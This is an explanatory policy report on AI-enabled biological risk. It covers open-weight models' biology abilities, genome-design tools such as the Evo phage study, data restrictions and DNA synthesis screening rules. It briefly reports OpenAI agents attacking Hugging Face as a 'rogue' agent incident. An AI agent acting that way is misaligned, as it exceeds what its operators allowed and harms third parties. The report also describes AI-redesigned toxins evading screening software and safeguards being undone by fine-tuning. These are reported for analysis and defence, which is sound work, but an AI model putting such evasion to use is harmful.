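This was sensible advice in 2024, when the published trials had found no clear uplift even from the best closed models, but the evidence has changed since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

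The nonprofit SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. In July, OpenAI said its own tests suggested that leading Chinese models lacked the kinds of protections built into American ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI competes with these models, but SaferAI's result is consistent with its claim.

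OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, almost a year before GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as these comparisons suggest, anyone can now download a model at about the level where OpenAI thought strong safeguards were necessary.

The main argument for limiting the release of open models is that a release can't be undone, whereas a company that discovers a danger in a closed model can tighten the filter the same day. The limit that Esvelt and colleagues suggested in 2024, based on tests of models with their safeguards removed, would not affect most open models.

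Opponents argue that defenders need open models too. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its co-founder Clement Delangue said that all defenders, not just a selected few, needed more powerful models without restrictions. Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes how American models' guardrails can hamper legitimate security work. The argument is weaker in biology because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, whereas a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours. RAND has concluded that attackers have a significant advantage over defenders in biological incidents, so giving both sides the same model may help the attackers more.

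A more practical objection is that an American limit would not bind Chinese developers. If their models stay about six months behind American ones, the limit would mostly delay the risk by six months. Meanwhile, American researchers and companies would lose the benefits of open models while their Chinese competitors kept them. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to strengthen other defences, but it would not be a lasting solution.

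The Stanford microbiologist David Relman calls the situation "a massive collective-action problem". Removing dangerous texts from the training data may be the most promising safeguard for open models, because it stays with the model after people download it. Chinese companies could adopt it without a treaty and without giving up control over their releases. It would not change the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

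## Do AI tools that design proteins and genomes need rules of their own?

Restrictions on chatbots depend on a company that runs the model and a conversation in which the model can refuse requests. Many biological design tools have neither, because academic groups often publish them for anyone to download and users enter sequences instead of questions. In 2025, two of these tools generated complete genomes for simple viruses that worked in the laboratory, so governments now have to decide whether the tools need separate rules, and whether those rules should apply to the models, the data or the laboratories.

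### How a design tool learns

A genome model such as Evo learns in much the same way as a chatbot, but from DNA instead of text. During training it reads a stretch of DNA, estimates how likely each of the four letters is to come next, and adjusts its parameters to do better:

p(next letter | all the letters before it)

Evolution has eliminated most genomes that don't work, so a model that becomes good at predicting the next letter of DNA picks up many of the patterns that working genomes share, even though nobody programmed them in. To generate a new sequence, the model starts from a short piece of DNA and repeatedly adds a likely next letter.

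Designing a genome by random guessing would be hopeless, because even a short viral genome of about 5,400 letters has 4⁵⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with more than 3,200 digits. Nearly all of them would do nothing, and a single wrong letter can ruin a working genome.

Tools for proteins often start from the shape or function the user wants. RFdiffusion, one example Chan and colleagues describe, proposes protein structures that meet the user's requirements. All these tools depend on laboratory data. AlphaFold learned from the structures of about 200,000 proteins in a public database. The National Academies consider the appearance of good data the best early sign that a new ability is coming.

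### Viruses designed by AI

The clearest demonstration so far comes from researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (preprint September 2025, final paper in *Science* August 2026), King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was a phage that biologists have studied for decades and that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Brian Hie, who led the work, explains in Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* that the template's familiarity let the team see how new the AI's changes were.

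Both models had already learned from more than two million phage genomes. The team trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from the template's family, generated thousands of candidates and used software to discard the unpromising ones. They selected 302 designs and built 285 of them. Sixteen of those (5.6%) produced working viruses.

The 16 designs that worked were fairly similar to natural genomes, matching their nearest natural relatives at 93% to 99% of positions. Three of the five designs with the fewest changes to their proteins worked, while most of the failures had hundreds of such changes. King and colleagues estimate that with random mutations, only about 2% of even the least altered genomes would have been viable, so the models had learned something useful.

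It is harder to say how much the models had learned, because random mutation is a weak comparison. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public comments on new papers, praised the laboratory work but criticized the team for not comparing the AI with explicit baselines. Without such baselines, readers can't tell how much of the success came from the AI rather than from skilled engineering around a well-known template.

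The team bred two strains of bacteria that resisted the template virus, then attacked them with a mixture of the template and the 16 AI-designed phages. The mixture overcame one strain after one round of regrowth and the other after two, while a similar mixture of natural phages still failed after five. Doctors could use phages like these against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But the ability to get past a host's defences would be alarming in a virus that infects people, which is why biosecurity researchers paid attention to an experiment on harmless bacteria.

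### What was out of reach in 2025

In March 2025, the National Academies judged that no tool could design a virus from scratch and said they knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. The phage preprint appeared six months later.

Whether it proved them wrong depends on what "from scratch" means. King and colleagues contrast their method with fully new design, because they worked from a template. But the models wrote complete, working genomes after learning from existing phage data, so the judgement about data now looks wrong for phages. It remains more plausible for viruses that infect people, which have different hosts and often far more complicated biology.

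The National Academies expected their findings to become outdated, so they recommended that the Defense Department and the government's AI testing institute adopt an "if-then" strategy. Officials would decide in advance which new datasets or abilities should prompt a closer look. One suggested trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. Sixteen successes in 285 attempts fits "predictably" only loosely, but it is close enough that a government following the advice should have started its assessment by now.

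### Why rules for chatbots fit badly

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead explains why policies for chatbots don't transfer well to biological design tools. A handful of large companies make the leading chatbots, so a government can meet with most of them together. Many research groups in many countries can afford to build design tools, which makes voluntary rules harder to sustain. A developer who dislikes one country's law can also move to another.

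Biologists also have a strong tradition of publishing their tools, partly so that others can check and build on the work. CAS, a scientific information service, counted 88 documents on genome design, of which 74 were journal articles and only eight were patents. A university group that publishes its model has no customers to vet or accounts to monitor.

Refusal training doesn't suit these tools either. A chatbot can decline when someone describes a harmful aim, but a genome model takes in one string of letters and returns another, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker could enter the same string.

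Even testing a design tool is riskier than testing a chatbot. Red-teaming a chatbot mostly shows whether it will reveal things that experts already know. Red-teaming a design tool might require finding out whether it can invent something worse than anything known, and testers could only be sure by making it. Halstead also doubts that compute thresholds would identify the dangerous tools. When he wrote, only three publicly known models exceeded the threshold for biological models in Biden's order.

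Sandbrink worried in 2023 that chatbots would learn to run design tools, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that agents built on chatbots can already choose and run some biological tools. If an agent does all the technical work, the chatbot's developer regains some control, because the user is again making requests in words. The developer has this control only if the agent runs on a company's computers, and it doesn't extend to experts who use the tools directly.

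### A survey of 1,131 tools

The most systematic attempt to find the dangerous tools is a survey by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the two organisations found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They scored 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, on the harmful uses each might assist and on how mature and available each was.

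| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 red tools (more than 60%) are open source. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the survey.

The 23% applies only to the advanced tools that the researchers picked out, so it doesn't mean that about 260 of the 1,131 tools are dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute, not measurements of uplift. Nobody has published a trial that compares what scientists can do with and without these tools, as Hong's trial did for chatbots. The survey is best treated as a list of what to examine first, which is how the researchers present it.

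Few developers have added their own safeguards. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post on that year's International AI Safety Report.

### The scientists' own promises

In March 2024 a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, and well over a hundred scientists eventually signed them. The signatories promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. This is a small burden for an honest laboratory, and it rewards suppliers that screen carefully.

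The promises show that leading scientists accept some responsibility for what they build. But nobody enforces them, and they don't bind people who didn't sign, which would include any attacker. Developers are also wary of testing for danger too eagerly. Halstead quotes their warning that evaluations need care "to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse". That worry is sensible, but it also gives developers a respectable reason not to test.

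### Leaving dangerous data out

Some developers have gone further and trained their models without the most worrying data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. ESM3's developers trained a version of their protein model without viral proteins.

Both models became worse at the excluded subject. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. King and colleagues go further and write that the exclusion "successfully" prevents the original Evo 2 from designing such viruses. Several of them also wrote the Evo 2 paper, so they are partly judging their own safeguard, and nobody can safely confirm the claim by building the designs. There is decent support for the weaker claim that leaving out the data removes a good deal of ability.

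Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that Evo 2 regained some of its ability after further training on the kind of data missing from its original training set. Two of them also helped write the Evo 2 paper, which makes the admission more credible.

Leaving data on human viruses out of a model's training makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses. Evo 2's exclusion was broad enough to affect research on crop and livestock viruses too. It covers only viruses, so it does not address toxins.

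### Grading the data by risk

If leaving data out of one model works only while the data is hard to get elsewhere, the next step is to restrict access to the data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, graded by what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else in biology | Anyone |
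| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users with managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance |

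The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system that holds the data. They would send in their code and take out only results that someone had checked. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the riskiest data, scientists could not take out the trained model either.

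The argument for starting with data is that computing power and programming skill are now easy to find, while good data on how viruses behave takes money, expertise and a laboratory to produce. Controls on data might even help open science, because developers have less reason to keep a model secret if nobody can easily get the data that would make it dangerous.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Their proposal responds to complaints about earlier research rules, which often relied on vague standards and bound only scientists with government grants. The board's rules would be specific and apply to everyone. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

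These promises matter because getting access to data can be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and some scientists find the decisions arbitrary. Secure systems large enough to train AI models would also be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask for public money to build one that small laboratories could afford to use.

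An emergency would be the hardest test of the scheme. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the controls would have worked in early 2020, when scientists around the world needed data on the new virus immediately. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is the right exception, but someone has to declare the outbreak significant, and data sharing may be most valuable before anyone is sure. Lifting the restrictions automatically on the first report of a cluster of human cases would be safer than waiting for a committee to decide.

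There is little evidence that grading data by risk would work. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses. They assume that data on how a virus behaves is much more dangerous than its sequence, yet they point out that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the levels are wrong and the most useful data is already public. The proposal wouldn't restrict that data, because it covers only newly created data. No one has shown, either, that a system built for analysing health records can support the training of a large AI model.

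The proposal also has less support than some reports suggest. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), they endorsed an appeal to prevent the misuse of these AI systems. They backed controls on data in general, while a much smaller group proposed the five levels.

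American policy mostly favours giving AI more scientific data. Axios contrasts the proposed data restrictions with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI on huge scientific datasets. The National Academies also want federal agencies to build large public datasets for AI developers. The two aims are compatible if only a small part of the data is restricted, but someone has to identify that part before the data goes online.

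### Controlling who uses the tools

NTI proposes managing access to these tools according to their level of risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the framework, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello. Anyone could use a harmless tool, but users of a risky one would have to show that they had a legitimate purpose.

This is close to the trusted access that OpenAI offers for GPT-Rosalind, which shows that a company can run such a system. A university group would find it harder. It would have to keep the model on its own servers instead of posting it online, pay for other people's computing, and decide whether a stranger's laboratory is genuine. Scientists who can't inspect a model also can't fully check its results. Funders could remove much of the burden by paying for a shared service that hosts risky tools and vets users.

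Managed access comes too late for at least eight of the 13 tools that the RAND survey rated red, because people can already download them. It could still work for their successors. NTI's spring 2026 review of the field found "steady, incremental progress", and keeping the next generation of tools on a server has some value if they are meaningfully better than today's. But no one has published a test of whether vetting keeps the wrong people out.

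### Watching the tools

Halstead suggests a cheaper first step, in which governments regularly review the published research on existing tools. Reviewers would list dangerous abilities and look for evidence of them, without running any experiments that might create new dangers. The results would stay confidential, because a ranked list of dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them.

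RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a plan to do roughly this continuously. A public website would give summaries, and trusted governments would see the detailed assessments. Developers would also get a calculator to estimate the risk of their tools before release.

Reviews of this kind place almost no burden on science, and the survey has shown that a research team can carry one out. But they can miss abilities that nobody has written about, and a review doesn't protect anyone unless a government acts on it. Halstead accepts that some tools might eventually need official approval before release. In the United States, CAISI would be the natural body to decide, but it can barely afford to test chatbots.

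### Controlling production instead

The remaining option is to leave the tools unregulated and control the step where someone turns a design into physical material, as the White House's research policy of July 2026 largely does for scientists with federal funding. A design on a computer is harmless, and the Congressional Research Service notes that scientists have to make and test it to learn whether it does anything.

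The phage experiment supports this. A team of specialists with excellent models still had to order DNA for hundreds of designs. They failed to build 17 of them, and almost 95% of the rest failed. An attacker would face similar odds, and each attempt would require more material. But laboratories are automating this work, and Chan and colleagues describe systems that design, make and test proteins, then feed the results back to the model. Cheaper attempts would make a low success rate less of an obstacle.

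Controls on production should come first, because they cover all 1,131 tools, including those people have already downloaded, and also cover attackers who use no AI. Halstead points out that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. These controls also let researchers design whatever they like on a computer. Their weakness is that suppliers mostly look for sequences resembling known threats, while design tools are meant to produce something different.

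That is a good reason to add a few narrow rules earlier in the process. Restricting new data of the most dangerous kind seems most worthwhile, since nobody can take the data back once it is public and very few scientists need it. The next most worthwhile step would be to host the riskiest future tools on a shared, vetted service. Requiring a licence for every design tool would be much harder to justify, because the people who assessed the tools for danger decided that half of the most advanced ones needed no immediate action.

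## Can screening of synthetic DNA orders contain the risk?

Screening DNA orders makes it harder to turn a dangerous design into something physical, but it can't contain the risk by itself. The United States adopted much stricter screening rules in November 2026. They apply only to people and institutions that take federal research money, and they don't take full effect until October 2027.

### Why so many people focus on the order

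ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes companies that make custom DNA and RNA as "one of the few chokepoints" between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it. Screening their orders works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a design tool or a published paper.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the focus on synthetic DNA is too narrow, because scientists have many ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, includes her comments. An attacker who already works in a laboratory that holds dangerous organisms may not need to order anything. Screening is therefore most useful against people who have the skill to build an organism but no legitimate way to get one.

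### How a company checks an order

Synthesis screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It usually looks at short overlapping stretches, called windows, so that a dangerous piece inside a long harmless order still shows up:

number of windows = length of order − length of window + 1

Screening an order in windows of 50 letters rather than 200 can pick up smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but it also produces more false alarms. Harmless organisms often share short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives, so a match of 50 letters is weaker evidence than a match of 200.

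If the software finds a sequence of concern, the company investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, as Jason Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack's company sells synthetic DNA. A vaccine laboratory that orders part of a virus it has studied for years will probably get the DNA, but the same order from someone with no laboratory and no explanation should not go through.

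The company should also report suspicious orders, because refusing them doesn't warn other companies, and keep records. After an attack, the records could help investigators find the person responsible, which might deter some people from trying.

Screening costs suppliers money. Gammack says that it delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away a sale, which a competitor that skips the checks may win. He calls the voluntary arrangement among suppliers "largely an honor system".

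### Toxins redesigned by AI

Software that looks for known threats may miss a sequence that AI has changed. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past the programs that DNA suppliers use. The programs' results varied widely before their makers updated them. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to still work as toxins.

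Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers ran their tests on a computer and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The software companies also released their fixes before the paper came out. This is how the system should work, and it suggests that screening can adapt quickly when someone well-meaning finds the problem first.

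The 97% figure comes from the designs in one study and may not hold as design tools improve. The software still missed about three in every hundred of the most worrying designs, although a design that evades it may fail in the laboratory. Hindustan Times argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them. It suggests that India could offer this as an affordable service to laboratories in poorer countries.

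### The 2024 framework

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history since 2002 as a series of reactive steps by the government and private organisations. The US government had encouraged screening since 2010 without requiring it. Biden's 2023 order on AI changed this by telling agencies to make screening a condition of research grants.

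OSTP, the White House's science office, issued a screening framework on 29 April 2024. It required anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says those suppliers had to screen every order, verify customers who wanted sequences of concern, report orders that looked illegitimate, keep records and protect their computer systems.

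But a supplier qualified by self-attestation, meaning it stated publicly, or told its customers and their funders, that it followed the rules. It could also choose its own screening software. A university had no good way to tell a careless company from a careful one, because both could publish the same statement.

Customers were supposed to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework.

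### Fifteen months late

Trump's order of 5 May 2025 gave OSTP 90 days to issue a new version of the screening framework. According to Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, the order said the new version should encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. "Verifiable" mattered most because it addressed the main weakness of self-attestation. The deadline passed in early August 2025 with no replacement.

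It is unclear which rules applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" the Biden framework, but the federal health preparedness agency's page on the framework still said in September 2026 that agencies would revise or replace it, and some lawyers treated its timetable as still in effect.

One part of that timetable was due on 13 October 2026, when the screening window was to shrink from 200 letters to 50 and the definition of a sequence of concern was to broaden. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explains that companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This goal is sensible now that AI can design sequences, but it is difficult because scientists don't know what many genes do, and a gene that is harmless in one organism may be harmful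 in another. The government had promised guidance before the deadline but had not issued any with eleven days left.

Earlier guidance from the health department, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, had already recommended the broader approach, with a 50-letter window and a definition that covered every sequence contributing to disease or toxicity, whether or not the government regulated the organism it came from. Suppliers had therefore known for some time where the rules were heading, but a company deciding whether to pay for new software in the summer of 2026 couldn't know whether the rule would still be in force in the autumn.

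### The policy of November 2026

The White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. The policy still relies on federal funding to make people comply. The main change is that the government no longer accepts suppliers' claims about their screening without verification.

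| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of that funding and anyone they pass it on to |
| How a supplier qualifies | States that it follows the rules | Obtains certification as an "Adherent Supplier" |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice | Must pass verification by NIST |
| Length of DNA screened | Stretches of 200 letters, with a change to 50 due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 letters or more |
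| Benchtop machines | Rules on who may buy one | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Records | Suppliers keep them | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years |

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and run red-team exercises against both screeners and suppliers. A common list should help honest suppliers. Until now they have often had to decide for themselves which sequences are of concern, and they could lose a sale by being stricter than a rival.

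The rule on benchtop machines closes a gap in supplier screening, which can't catch laboratories that print their own DNA because they don't place orders. Under the new policy, a verified screener must approve each job before the machine runs it. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and a bar on new funding for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to stop staff from buying DNA on a personal credit card from whichever company is cheapest.

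The 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal funding, so 王 overstates how new the obligation is when describing the policy as turning voluntary self-discipline into a firm requirement for the first time. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, is more precise about the change and sees the requirement to verify that screening happens as real progress.

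### What the critics think is missing

Esvelt, who bought the DNA for the White House box in 2023, welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but most of his objections are about whom it covers. It binds only researchers with federal funding, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders.

The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI calls this an aspiration, because nothing in the policy enforces it. A supplier with both university and private customers might screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The second group matters most, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to be buying with federal funding.

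Esvelt also doubts that a minimum length of 50 letters is low enough, because someone could spread an order among several companies. A piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, argues that suppliers should share information to address split orders. The new reports to the FBI might help, but only if someone has the job of comparing them and the law lets companies share details about their customers.

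Gronvall adds that the policy covers newly made benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require them to. The gap will shrink as old machines wear out, though that could take years. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they can tell nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has made DNA screening one of its main programmes.

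NIST may be the weakest part of the plan. It has to write the standards, test the software, check suppliers and keep the list up to date, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the money. It already has a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, but it also houses the government's AI testing centre, which has been short of money and directors. If NIST can't verify screeners in time, the government will have to delay the rules or accept untested software.

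The rules phase in over 340 days. Esvelt expects them to create a lot of extra work for each institution's biosafety staff. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, advises organisations to start working out how the rules will affect them before the purchasing deadlines. Large universities can probably manage this, but a small laboratory with one administrator will find it harder, and a mistake could hurt it just as much.

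A later president can also easily undo or revise the policy, as Trump revised Biden's, and the text calls for a review at least every four years. A company that invests in better screening because of this policy is relying on the next administration to keep it.

### The case for a law

Congress could address several of these problems by requiring every supplier to screen. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the letter's supporters.

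Screening places the burden mainly on DNA suppliers and imposes very little on AI developers, so the heads of AI companies who signed the letter were asking Congress to regulate another industry. They may still be right, but their signatures deserve less weight than they would on a letter asking for limits on their own models.

The DNA suppliers' support is more impressive, because they would have to do the screening. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. They also have a commercial interest, since most already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large suppliers might, for example, favour paperwork requirements that a start-up couldn't afford. Public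 money for open-source screening software would reduce that danger.

Congress has been considering the idea for several years. A bill by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, went into a Senate package on pandemic preparedness in 2023. Two newer bills are now the main candidates:

- S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, comes from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, Minnesota Democrat. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that it would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers. It would also give NIST a "sandbox" for trying out biosecurity tools, and require a review of gaps and overlaps in federal oversight.
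- H.R. 10197 is a narrower House bill from August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, Pennsylvania Democrat. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) dates its introduction to 31 August and lists it as still in committee.

Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress opens in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and aims for a law early in the next Congress, so it doesn't seem to expect one sooner. NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

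These bills have attracted support from both parties, and the suppliers want a law. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter asking the White House for mandatory standards, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The most likely obstacle is that Congress passes few laws of any kind. The November policy might even delay the bills by letting members believe that the White House has already solved the problem.

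California's legislature took up similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a federal law, because suppliers would struggle with a different rule in each state and buyers could order elsewhere. His objection is fair, but a state as important to biotechnology as California could still influence how companies behave nationwide.

### Suppliers in other countries

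An American law would still leave out foreign companies that don't sell to Americans. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, though that figure doesn't measure how much DNA they make or how carefully they check orders. But a screening system can fail because of one lax supplier, even a small one.

Other governments have started to act:

- The British government publishes DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which gives advice to both the companies that sell synthetic DNA and the people who buy it. Guidance can set expectations, but a supplier that ignores it faces less risk than one that breaks a law.
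- The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI. If the law passes with that part intact, it would bind suppliers whether or not their customers take public money, which would go further than the American policy.
- New Zealand has an initiative of its own, which Hopkins compares with those in Britain and the EU.

No published international rule binds all of these countries' suppliers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists barriers to adopting screening, including the cost of developing tools, the need to adapt to existing commercial practices, and the work of extending screening to other countries and benchtop machines.

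Hopkins thinks the size of the American market may do more than diplomacy to get foreign companies to screen orders. A foreign company that wants to sell DNA to an American university will need certification, and having paid for it, the company may screen its other customers too. This could spread screening among large exporters quite quickly, but it would have less effect on a small supplier that sells only in its own country.

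ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI. It argues that the subject is narrow, that each side could check the other's compliance relatively easily, and that neither has a strong reason to refuse, since both would suffer in a pandemic and neither would have to slow down its AI companies. Checking compliance might be harder than it suggests, though, because the most convincing test is to place suspicious orders with the other country's suppliers and see whether they fill them.

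### How much screening would be enough?

Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants ordinary customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly 80% of suppliers screened and that 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order:

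0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

So 72% of all suppliers would stop the order. That would deter many people, especially if each attempt carried a real chance of a visit from the police, but it wouldn't reliably stop a patient person who knew which companies were careless. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies to keep it hard for an attacker to work out which suppliers might let an order through. This is awkward to combine with certification, since honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified.

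Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has championed screening, write that technical advances in the last six months, including more capable AI agents, mean that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further updates. They are supporting better software, but they accept that screening could become less robust than they once hoped and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

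Governments are also starting to consider checks at companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. These checks would catch some people whom DNA screening misses, but they would also create more paperwork for honest biologists. Governments should therefore probably add them only where a dangerous request is both plausible and easy to recognise.

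### Would the money do more in vaccines and hospitals?

Gronvall considers screening necessary but calls it one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccine development, hospital preparedness and other measures for the next pandemic, whether it is natural or caused by a person.

The anthrax letters of 2001 support her argument. Screening DNA orders would not have stopped them, because the scientist the FBI held responsible worked in a laboratory that already had the bacterium. The response to the attack mattered a great deal. The attack infected 22 people and killed five, and about 32,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, according to Hindustan Times. Decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. But anthrax was a known disease that doesn't normally spread between people, and doctors had a drug for it. A new virus could infect millions before a vaccine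 was ready.

Whether screening would save more lives than better vaccines and hospitals depends partly on how likely a deliberate pandemic is. In an invented example, every pandemic kills ten million people, and each year there is a 2% chance of a natural one and a 0.2% chance of a deliberate one. On average, natural pandemics would kill 200,000 people a year and deliberate ones 20,000. Better vaccines and hospitals that cut deaths in any pandemic by a tenth would save 22,000 lives a year, and screening that prevented half of the deliberate pandemics would save 10,000.

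If the chance of a deliberate pandemic were 1% a year instead, vaccines and hospitals would save 30,000 lives and screening would save 50,000. Under these assumptions, the two would save the same number of lives at 0.5%. Nobody knows the real figure, and people who think AI is raising it quickly have good reason to value screening more than Gronvall does. Her argument is very strong for anyone who doubts that AI helps much, because her measures would save lives even if no one ever attempted an attack.

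Screening and vaccines also draw mostly on different sources of money. Suppliers and their customers pay for most of the screening, and the government's main expense for it is the testing at NIST. Vaccines against diseases that may never appear have few private buyers, so governments have to pay for most of that work.

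## What have legislatures required of AI developers?

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on the most capable AI models, but the US Congress had passed none. The laws mainly require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological ones, and to report serious incidents. None of them bans companies from releasing models above a set level of biological ability.

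### State laws

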